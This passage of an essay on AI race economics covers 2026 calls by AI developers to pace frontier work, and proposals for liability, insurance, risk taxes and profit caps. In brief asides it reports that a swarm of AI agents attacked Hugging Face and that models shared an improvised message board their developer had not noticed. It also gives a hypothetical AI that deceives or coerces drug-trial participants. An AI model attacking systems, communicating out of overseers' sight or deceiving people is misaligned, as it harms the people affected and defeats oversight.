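Employees called for preparations to slow AI development before their employers endorsed the idea. In July 2026, staff at the leading developers published an open letter about "pacing the frontier" (the most advanced AI development). According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which would require much less sacrifice from a developer than actually slowing down.

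The Hugging Face attack then made the question more urgent. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed when they learned that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to a shared, improvised message board. OpenAI noticed this only after the attack.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers. He now believed an extra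 year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately, but they slow a developer only slightly. Developers were to make the larger sacrifice, a slower pace, together. He wrote that a coordinated plan would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

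*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but he later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would hide each developer's progress from its rivals, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Musk's company had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development and infrastructure.

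According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Jensen Huang also disagreed. He heads the chipmaker Nvidia, which earns its money from the construction that a slowdown would reduce.

On 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation that would bind every leading developer. Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report.

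### Why developers might want rules for everyone

Developers who sincerely fear a catastrophe would ask for a common rule, since slowing down alone achieves little and might lose them the prize. So would developers who fear only each other, because cutting back together would save them money without changing anyone's chances of winning. Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, cited by UA.News, similarly argues that each more capable AI model costs far more than the last, so a slower race would make it easier for investors to see how the labs could make a profit.

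Competitors who agree to slow AI development may be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring the slowdown would remove this legal risk.

David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Anthropic could benefit from such rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down, and that the company was preparing to sell shares. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doesn't think Amodei should set the pace.

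Amodei's proposals only partly fit this accusation. He wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare small newcomers, although he leaves regulators to decide where the line falls. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a company seeking easy rules would usually prefer one weak national law. Public pressure may have influenced his position on the states. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and one of its main lobbyists promised to revise the part about overriding state laws.

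The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that capture usually happens slowly and in private, and that businesses lose power over an issue as the public starts to care about it. This makes capture less likely while AI safety is in the news, but it is less reassuring about the detailed rules that officials would write later.

Voluntary restraint is better evidence of sincerity than support for a law, because the company gives something up even if its rivals do nothing. Alongside the delay, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. But restraint can also bring commercial benefits that offset some of the sacrifice, such as helping a developer hire the best researchers. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's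 responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

### What investors have paid for

Developers have warned their investors in writing. OpenAI advised investors in its for-profit arm to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Anthropic acknowledged catastrophic and existential risks in its October 2026 filing. The next month, investors bought $81 billion of its shares in the largest initial public offering on record.

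Investors could also read about the potential revenue. Karpf writes that Anthropic had been boasting of a $30 trillion total addressable market, which is the revenue a company would take in if it won every possible customer. That is about half of what the world pays for work in a year. Companies list every risk they can think of partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so investors may have given the warnings less weight than the $30 trillion figure.

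Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, when it announced its delay, adding roughly $200 billion to its value. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to reduce sales without bringing any benefit, but it is impossible to tell from one day's trading how much of the rise came from the delay. That same day, a broker began recommending the shares and, according to UA.News, they joined an MSCI stock index, which obliges funds that copy the index to buy them.

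Share prices also reveal little about fear of extinction, since a dead investor has no use for money. Interest rates are more informative. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should make borrowers pay more to attract savings. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023), using a standard formula:

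real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × yearly growth in consumption

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and γ again measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If impatience is 1 percent a year and γ is 1, the real rate should be 3 percent when people expect ordinary growth of 2 percent and no risk of extinction. It should be 21 percent if they expect growth of 20 percent instead, and 13 percent if they expect ordinary growth and a 10 percent yearly risk of extinction.

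For most of 2025, the US government could borrow for thirty years at about 2.5 percent above inflation, which suggests that investors gave little weight to either belief. Investors could be wrong. Those who expect an upheaval may also lack the money to move such a large market, and might have to wait years for a bet on higher rates to pay off.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tracked US bonds around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term interest rates tended to fall and stay lower. If the releases had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was more likely, rates should have risen. The study covers a small number of releases, all older than the systems that alarmed developers in 2026.

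So investors seem to have priced in neither a catastrophe nor an unlimited prize. After its first days of trading, Anthropic's value settled at around $1.3 trillion, below the lowest of the earlier estimates of a developer's prize.

### Whether the size of the prize explains it

All the leading developers are pursuing the same prize, so nobody can compare them with similar firms pursuing a smaller one. Evidence from other industries suggests that companies will neglect safety for much smaller payoffs. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus for aircraft sales when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. A company in a market worth a few billion dollars could likewise have reason to put an exception for rivals' actions in its safety policy.

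National rivalry would lead developers to act in much the same way. Amodei refuses to stop development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Someone who believed this would hurry even if his company never made a profit.

Developers may also accept the risks because they believe AI will turn out well. Amodei says he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would be the most effective way to speed up medical research, and he believes that the right choices can make its risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But if he does believe it, he would think AI worth the risk even for a modest payoff.

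The size of the expected payoff explains how much companies invest in AI better than it explains how careful developers are. Companies would not invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year for a small market, but they could weaken their promises and take only short pauses even if the market were small. The pauses do rule out the crudest version of the argument, in which no developer ever gives up time for safety. If Anthropic's safety work isn't ready in January, its delay will become a harder test of its willingness to wait, because each further month would use up more of its lead.

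## Making developers pay for the risk

If developers take too much risk because other people would bear most of the harm, one remedy is to charge them for it. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed such charges in 1920, and economists still call them Pigouvian taxes. A factory that saves $1 million by pouring dye into a river would stop if it had to pay for the $3 million loss to fishermen.

A catastrophe may never happen, so the charge has to cover the expected harm. At the earlier figure of $1 million a life, the loss from everyone dying would be $8,000 trillion. A developer whose system had a 1 percent chance of causing that would owe $80 trillion before launch.

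That is nearly three quarters of the world's annual output, and about 60 times Anthropic's value after its first days of trading. A company with that valuation could afford the charge for a risk of at most about one in 6,000. If the risk were 10 to 25 percent, as some AI leaders have suggested, the charge would amount to a ban.

Making developers pay for the risk would reward every improvement in safety, unlike an ordinary ban. Halving a 1 percent risk would save the developer $40 trillion, and it could choose the cheapest way to do so. The firm in an earlier example, which wouldn't wait a year to cut its risk from 20 to 17 percent, would save $240 trillion by waiting.

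### Damages after the event

Courts normally make people pay after they have done harm. This works badly for catastrophes, because there might be nobody left to sue, the firm couldn't pay for the damage, and any fixed fine matters little next to a large enough payoff.

Courts are better suited to handling smaller accidents, but American law makes those cases hard to win too. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil identifies two gaps: victims generally have to prove that the developer was negligent, and courts can award only limited punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss).

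Weil would close the first gap with strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that the law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. Strict liability would make it easier for victims of a rogue AI agent to win compensation, but it wouldn't make a developer take into account deaths that no court could compensate.

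### Large penalties for small accidents

For those deaths, Weil proposes punitive damages. If a system does limited harm in a way that shows it could have done far worse, the developer would pay for the worse outcome too. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer was lucky that the system's faults came to light without everyone being killed.

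Weil calculates the punitive damages for each victim as

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could be compensated for, such as extinction. CP is this victim's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss from accidents that courts can compensate. EP measures how much precautions against this kind of accident would also reduce N. If precautions that halved the victim's expected harm would also halve N, EP is 1, and if they would cut N by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all compensable accidents.

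Say the system had a one in a million chance of causing extinction, so N is $8 billion. It also had a 10 percent chance of causing $400 million of injuries in the trial, so CT is $40 million. If EP equals EA, a patient who lost $1 million would receive $200 million in punitive damages, and all the patients together would receive $80 billion. Because the injuries had a 10 percent chance of happening, the developer's expected punitive payment is $8 billion, which equals N.

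But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done, which in this example would make it $400 million instead of $40 million. The developer would then pay $8 billion one time in ten, so its expected payment would be only a tenth of what it should be. To charge the full amount, courts have to divide by the harm someone would have predicted beforehand, which is harder to establish.

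They also have to estimate N. Weil would have testers list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe, then estimate the chance that it could carry out each one and the chance that it would if it could. If a system had a 1 percent chance of being able to carry out a plan, and a one in 10,000 chance of doing so if it could, that plan would add one in a million to the risk. The total would be a minimum, since testers would miss some possibilities. Juries would have to judge the risk by what a reasonable developer should have known before the accident.

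*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The patient's award in the example is 200 times her loss, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be constitutional. The paper also argues that such an indirect and noisy signal is unlikely to make developers more careful.

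A developer could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger. For example, it might have a lawyer check every letter to the patients but leave the AI just as willing to deceive people. Weil acknowledges this problem and relies on EP to reduce it, because accidents that are easy to prevent separately from the large danger would carry smaller penalties, but a developer that prevented every small accident would still pay nothing.

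The developer's ability to pay also limits what punitive damages can do. With the same odds of an accident in the trial, an extinction risk of one in 60,000 would produce awards large enough to take everything from a company worth $1.3 trillion. A greater risk would not increase what the company could lose. Punitive damages could therefore make developers more careful about very small risks of catastrophe, but have much less effect on the larger risks that some of their leaders describe.

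### Compulsory insurance and state backstops

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for risk before an accident happens. An insurer that expects to cover the damage has a reason to inspect the developer, charge it more for dangerous systems and refuse to cover the worst risks. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, presented at Harvard Law School in February 2026, Weil proposed requiring developers to buy more cover as their models' dangerous capabilities increase.

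The usual model is nuclear power. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance for their own plants, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together, these provide about $16 billion. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for the most advanced AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, so victims wouldn't have to work out which supplier or customer was at fault. The law would cap the developer's liability.

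Trout thinks insurance would also help with the winner's curse, which is related to the unilateralist's curse. In the winner's curse, the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. An insurer with money at stake could correct a developer's overconfidence about its own safety.

The cap makes the liability insurable, but it also leaves most of the catastrophe's expected harm out of the price. If an insurer would have to pay at most $20 billion, a 1 percent chance of the worst outcome costs it an expected $200 million, one 400,000th of the full $80 trillion charge. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses $20 billion as a practical test of whether developers could pay for a disaster, because insurers could plausibly cover most of that amount.

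*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes more layers of coverage. Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors, who lose it if a specified disaster happens, and the rest of the industry would share the cost of any damage that would bankrupt the developer responsible. The report notes that scholars disagree about punitive damages. Limiting or banning them would make liability easier to insure, because insurers need a predictable maximum loss. Weil wants to expand them so that developers also pay for catastrophes that nearly happened, using a formula that can produce awards of almost any size.

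A government could cover losses too large for private insurers, as some already do for terrorism and nuclear accidents. How much this helps depends on what the government charges. If it promised to pay all claims above $20 billion and charged nothing, a trillion-dollar developer could cause far more damage than that and still keep most of its value, so the promise would encourage risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* therefore favours premiums that reflect each developer's risk. The paper argues that this would lead to less litigation than Weil's plan and show developers more clearly which dangers to reduce.

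Unlike private insurers, a government could also include extinction in the premium, even though nobody would ever make a claim. The premium would then be a Pigouvian tax, and at a 1 percent risk it would again be $80 trillion.

### What insurers and legislators have done

Insurers have so far moved away from covering AI. *The coverage gap* reports that in 2025, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. The article cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They have more trouble with a fault in one widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Fasken's *Insurers Could Pull Back From AI Coverage* (2025) describes the same fear.

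New standard policy wording that took effect in January 2026 lets insurers exclude injuries, property damage and some other claims arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Before this, many policies covered AI accidents because they didn't mention them. The exclusion is optional, and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) says many traditional policies still cover AI losses. These changes mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they show how wary insurers are of losses that hit many policyholders at once.

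AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. Insurers who specialize in AI estimate that the largest companies could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Munich Re, one of the few firms that insure errors by AI models, covers up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who heads the AI insurer Testudo, said developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some industry officials have called for a government backstop.

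Anthropic's share filing similarly warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. A law that immediately required $20 billion of cover could therefore stop every leading developer, including the most careful.

Legislators in Washington took up liability after the summer's AI attacks. By mid-September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care, which would require developers to show they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that government auditors might test products and that part of the bill would block some state laws. President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new AI rules because existing powers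 were enough.

On 30 September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). By mid-October, the Trump administration was also promoting legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland expects this to lead to fights over who pays (2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

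Of these ideas, the duty of care depends least on a developer's wealth, because officials could enforce it before anyone was hurt. But the negotiators hadn't publicly settled what "reasonable" would mean.

### Money posted in advance

Tan proposes that a developer put money beyond its own reach before it deploys a superhuman system. An independent custodian could hold it, or the developer could put its own capital into a form of catastrophe bond. To see how much money this would take, let K be the amount that the first developer to deploy would lose in a catastrophe. As before, I is the cost of deployment and D is each player's loss from a catastrophe. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the two players can expect

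leader: (1 − p)V − p(D + K) − I

follower: −pD

The shared loss, pD, still cancels out when a player compares the two, but K doesn't, because only the leader pays it. Going first is now better if

V > (I + pK)/(1 − p)

Counting both players' losses, deployment is worthwhile only if

V > (I + 2pD)/(1 − p)

The two conditions match when K = 2D, so the leader has to be liable for the whole loss to both players. In the earlier example, the risk is 20 percent, deployment costs 1 and each player would lose 100.

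| Liability, K | Prize above which a player goes first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 26.25 |
| 200 | 51.25 |

A developer without a rival would already count its own loss, so it would need to be liable only for the other player's. In a race, its own loss also cancels out of its decision, so liability must cover both losses. This doubles the necessary liability for two states that would suffer equally, but makes almost no difference for a company, whose private loss is a tiny part of the world's.

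Liability of 2D corrects the decision about whether to deploy but doesn't remove the pressure to go first. With a prize of 60, the two players together would gain an expected 7 from deployment. The leader would still expect to lose 13, counting its possible liability, and would go first only because the follower expects to lose 20.

The formula assumes that the developer forfeits the money only if there is a catastrophe, when nobody could collect it. Tan therefore suggests that a developer should forfeit the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe follows. Because the loss would then be certain, K would no longer need to be multiplied by p, and the right amount would fall from 2D to 2pD, or from 200 to 40 in the example.

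This is the same as the original risk charge. For a 1 percent risk to the whole world, the developer would have to post $80 trillion instead of $8,000 trillion, and it could afford neither. Tan accepts that nobody could post the full amount but argues that a smaller sum would still help. It might not help much if the prize is very large. A firm facing a 20 percent risk and a $200 billion investment would need a prize of $250 billion to justify going first. If it were also certain to forfeit $100 billion, it would need a prize of $375 billion.

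The same $100 billion could do much more to make developers wait for a certificate. In Gan's model, a month of speed is worth about 2.75 percent of a lab's stake, or a little over $80 billion if the stake is $3 trillion. A developer would rather wait a month than lose the $100 billion, but it might not wait two. The certificate would also have to be good evidence of safety, and no test can yet show that a superhuman system is safe.

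Tan also argues that certification aimed at smaller disasters would reduce the risk of extinction, because both come from the same failure to make AI do what people intend. This is plausible for some failures, but it has the problem Weil acknowledges, that developers might learn to prevent the small disasters without fixing the cause of the large one.

### Taxing a technology or delaying it

A government can also tax the use of a new technology while people find out how dangerous it is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to do serious harm. If it does, some industries that use it won't be able to switch back, and the harm will be greater the more capable the technology has become.

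In the paper's main example, people initially see a 20 percent chance of such a disaster. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without one lowers the estimated chance, which falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the least dangerous uses, and then speed up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year.

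In this model, if the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A faster-growing technology can do more damage, and delay gives up a smaller share of its benefits. As the growth rate approaches the rate at which people discount the future, the benefits become almost infinite, which strengthens the case for waiting, and the best level of adoption falls towards zero.

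This holds only if the harm after a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. When the harm is smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption. The model also assumes that how fast people learn about the danger doesn't depend on how widely they use the technology. If they could learn only by using it, they would learn less by waiting.

Firms adopt too early because they count only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman derive a yearly tax that would correct this:

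tax = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ)/(ρ − g) × Q

μ is the chance that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if so. The chance that the industry can't switch back is η. Q is the technology's productivity, which in this example equals the industry's output. The harm to society is δ times Q, and the firm bears γ times Q. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate, converts a growing yearly harm into a single sum.

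In an industry where the harm would be three times output and the firm would bear a third of it, δ − γ is 2. With μ at 20 percent, λ at 5 percent, η at one half and a discount rate of 4 percent, the tax is 71 percent of output if the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and five times output if it grows by 3.8 percent. No firm could pay five times its output for long, so this tax too amounts to a ban on a fast-growing technology.

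The correct tax differs by industry, and a government may not know enough to set each one. A single tax for all industries delays adoption, but it can't change which industries adopt first. For example, a social network might profit from spreading disinformation even if that damages a democracy. It would adopt the technology before a hospital with more to lose, even if the hospital's use was safer for everyone else. A single tax works perfectly only if the industries that would do the most harm to others would also suffer the most themselves.

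The government can change the order in which industries adopt the technology by letting low-risk industries use it freely and barring the others from using it until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some restriction of this kind always improves on doing nothing when firms bear less than the full harm. Adding a tax improves the result further. They don't consider taxes collected after a disaster, because a threat to collect them may not be credible. By then, every firm that could stop using the technology would have done so, and collecting the tax would not change any firm's choice of technology.

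Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds instead that in many scenarios liability after harm occurs works better than advance restrictions, and he recommends rules that respond to new information. This is a strong argument for relying on the courts when people can survive and repair the harm. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because the decisive information would come too late to use.

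A limit on what developers may do also applies however large the prize is. An $80 trillion charge, by contrast, would stop a developer that expected to earn $50 trillion, but not one that could raise the money and expected to earn $2.7 quadrillion. Economists usually see this as an advantage of charges, since the most valuable projects go ahead, but much of a developer's prize could be money that would otherwise have gone to workers. A project could therefore be worth the charge to the developer without being worth the risk to society.

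### Unknown risks, foreign rivals and lost benefits

All of these charges require someone to estimate the risk. Lowering the estimate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent cuts the charge from $80 trillion to $8 trillion, and Shane Legg's range of 5 to 50 percent would put it between $400 trillion and $4,000 trillion. Developers know their systems best and would have a strong incentive to argue for a low figure. Since no developer could pay any of these amounts, a wrong estimate matters most for smaller risks, where a tenfold error could decide whether a project goes ahead.

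A charge in one country could also drive developers abroad or let foreign rivals build superhuman AI first. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told reporters in September that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without harming America's "ability to stay ahead in the AI race". A modest insurance requirement might meet that condition, but an $80 trillion charge wouldn't. Governments could instead charge any company that sells AI in their market, wherever it is based. That would give foreign developers a reason to comply, unless they planned to keep their superhuman systems for their own use.

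Liability can also discourage useful work. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers all benefited from limits on liability. Galasso and Luo (2022) found that patenting of medical implants fell by about a third after it seemed that liability for them might be extended. Weil replies that developers of advanced AI create dangers whose costs they don't bear, and that liability addresses this directly.

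His reply is right about the harm, but developers don't collect most of the benefits either. A system might be worth $6.8 quadrillion to society and $50 trillion to its developer, with a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. Its expected benefit to society, $6.7 quadrillion, would be more than 80 times the expected harm of $80 trillion. But the developer would lose about $30 trillion on average if it paid the charge, so it would refuse. A government that wanted the system built would have to lower the charge or pay the developer for the benefits to others, which would make the prize even larger.

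## Capping or sharing the prize

Charging developers for risk doesn't shrink the prize. If the prize is what makes them hurry, another remedy is to make winning worth less or losing less painful. A law or contract could cap what a developer keeps at a fixed sum, such as $1 trillion, give the public a percentage of whatever the developer earns, or pay part of the winnings to the developers that lost.

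### Why a percentage is not a cap

Taking a percentage of an unlimited prize still leaves the developer an unlimited amount, so only an absolute cap limits V. If the public took 90 percent of $2.7 quadrillion, the highest earlier estimate of V, the developer would still keep $270 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output.

The difference between capping and sharing the prize matters most when a developer is betting on a small chance of an enormous payoff. In an earlier example, a firm invested $200 billion despite a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. If it avoided catastrophe, it had a one in 1,000 chance of winning $2.7 quadrillion, so its expected gain was $1.15 trillion. If the public took half of any prize, the firm would still expect to gain $475 billion, but with a cap of $2 trillion, it would expect to lose about $199 billion.

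A cap limits risk-taking much less when the firm is confident of a large prize. Suppose the firm invests $200 billion and would lose another $100 billion in a catastrophe. With a cap of $2 trillion, ten times its investment, it would accept a risk of up to 86 percent. Reducing that to 10 percent would require a cap of about $233 billion. Investors could then make a profit of at most 17 percent, and few would invest in such a risky venture for that return.

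A cap also gives the firm less to protect. The $10 billion safety program in an earlier example was well worth buying when the prize was $10 trillion. If a cap cuts the prize to $500 billion, the program is worth only $6 billion to the firm, which won't pay for it. So a cap might make a race less intense but make a developer without rivals more careless.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, a leading developer that began as a nonprofit in 2015, set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 that capped returns for investors and employees. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money and still serve its mission. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, a multiple it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". Anything beyond that would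 go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's 100-fold cap on returns was generous. TechCrunch pointed out that someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after earning $1 billion. OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples later and negotiated them with each investor. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

The cap limited what investors and employees could receive, but not what OpenAI as a whole could earn. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and it might have hurried to earn returns above the cap if it wanted the money for good causes. OpenAI reduced board members' personal temptation by letting only those without a financial stake vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

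By 2024 the cap was making it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Investors put in $6.6 billion late that year, but the funding would become debt unless OpenAI adopted a structure without profit caps, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*.

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it would drop the cap. Altman wrote in a letter to employees that it had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did now that there were many strong companies. He also said that making AI available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. Fortune (2025) reported that he also justified the change by saying that demand for AI was higher than OpenAI had expected and that more capital would make it easier to buy other companies.

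Altman's first reason is only partly convincing. If competition holds profits down, investors will rarely reach a cap, so keeping it should cost them little. Yet these investors wrote its removal into their terms. The cap was also no longer remote. OpenAI was worth about $300 billion by then, so anyone who had invested at a $3 billion valuation would have had a paper gain of nearly a hundredfold, before dilution.

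His argument about raising money is better. Anthropic and xAI had no such cap, and an investor choosing between similar companies would prefer the one with unlimited returns. A cap at one company, like a slowdown at one company, therefore gives an advantage to competitors that don't adopt one.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. It held a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but doesn't give an amount.

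OpenAI replaced an absolute cap with a percentage. The table shows what the nonprofit would get under each, excluding the warrant and assuming everyone else's caps totaled $1 trillion.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $50 trillion | $49 trillion | $13 trillion |

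The percentage pays the nonprofit sooner, and is better for it if OpenAI becomes an ordinary giant company. Taylor (2025) stresses in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation gets "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. But the cap was designed for the case in which OpenAI succeeds on an unprecedented scale, and there the public loses a great deal from the change. Opponents of the restructuring argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that OpenAI's founders had given it a legally enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors.

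It's hard to say whether the cap ever made OpenAI more careful. OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off much of the present race while the cap was in force, so a limit of that size didn't stop it from racing.

### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI also promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This promise would matter more in a close race. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2019 the company added that it was willing to merge with such an organization even if its own investors got nothing.

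In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts its precautions because the runner-up would rather risk a catastrophe than lose. A leader that trusted the runner-up to stop could proceed carefully, and the developers would not have to share the prize.

But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies. Developers tend to think their rivals are more dangerous than they are, so each could sincerely make this promise and never find a project that deserved its help. The charter also leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", which the companies would have to negotiate when they had the most to lose.

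It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still holds. The charter was still on its website in August 2026, but the new list that Altman (2026) set out in April, in *Our principles*, doesn't mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) noticed. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. A company could do that and then resume racing. In November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted many companies to succeed, and not a race with a "sole winner", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. That goal gives them a reason to make losing less bad, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing.

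### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different kind of promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Developers would sign a contract now, while nobody knows who will win, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The amount would depend on a firm's yearly profit as a share of world output, so a merely successful company would owe nothing. The proposal's illustrative brackets work like those of an income tax. The middle column converts them to dollars at today's world output of about $110 trillion.

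| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In today's dollars | Part given away |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Below $110 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11 trillion | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. A developer that made $2 trillion in a year would pay 1 percent of $990 billion and 20 percent of $900 billion, or about $190 billion in total. Above the top threshold, a developer would still keep half of each additional dollar, so the clause doesn't cap the prize.

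Because the brackets are linked to world output, a developer would owe less on the same income if AI made the whole world richer. In the middle estimate of V given earlier, a developer eventually earns about $4.9 trillion a year. At today's world output, it would give away about $780 billion of that. But the estimate assumes that world output has risen to $750 trillion, which moves the developer down into the 1 percent bracket, where it would owe only about $42 billion. The brackets would therefore take a substantial part of a developer's income only if it earned a large share of the world's income.

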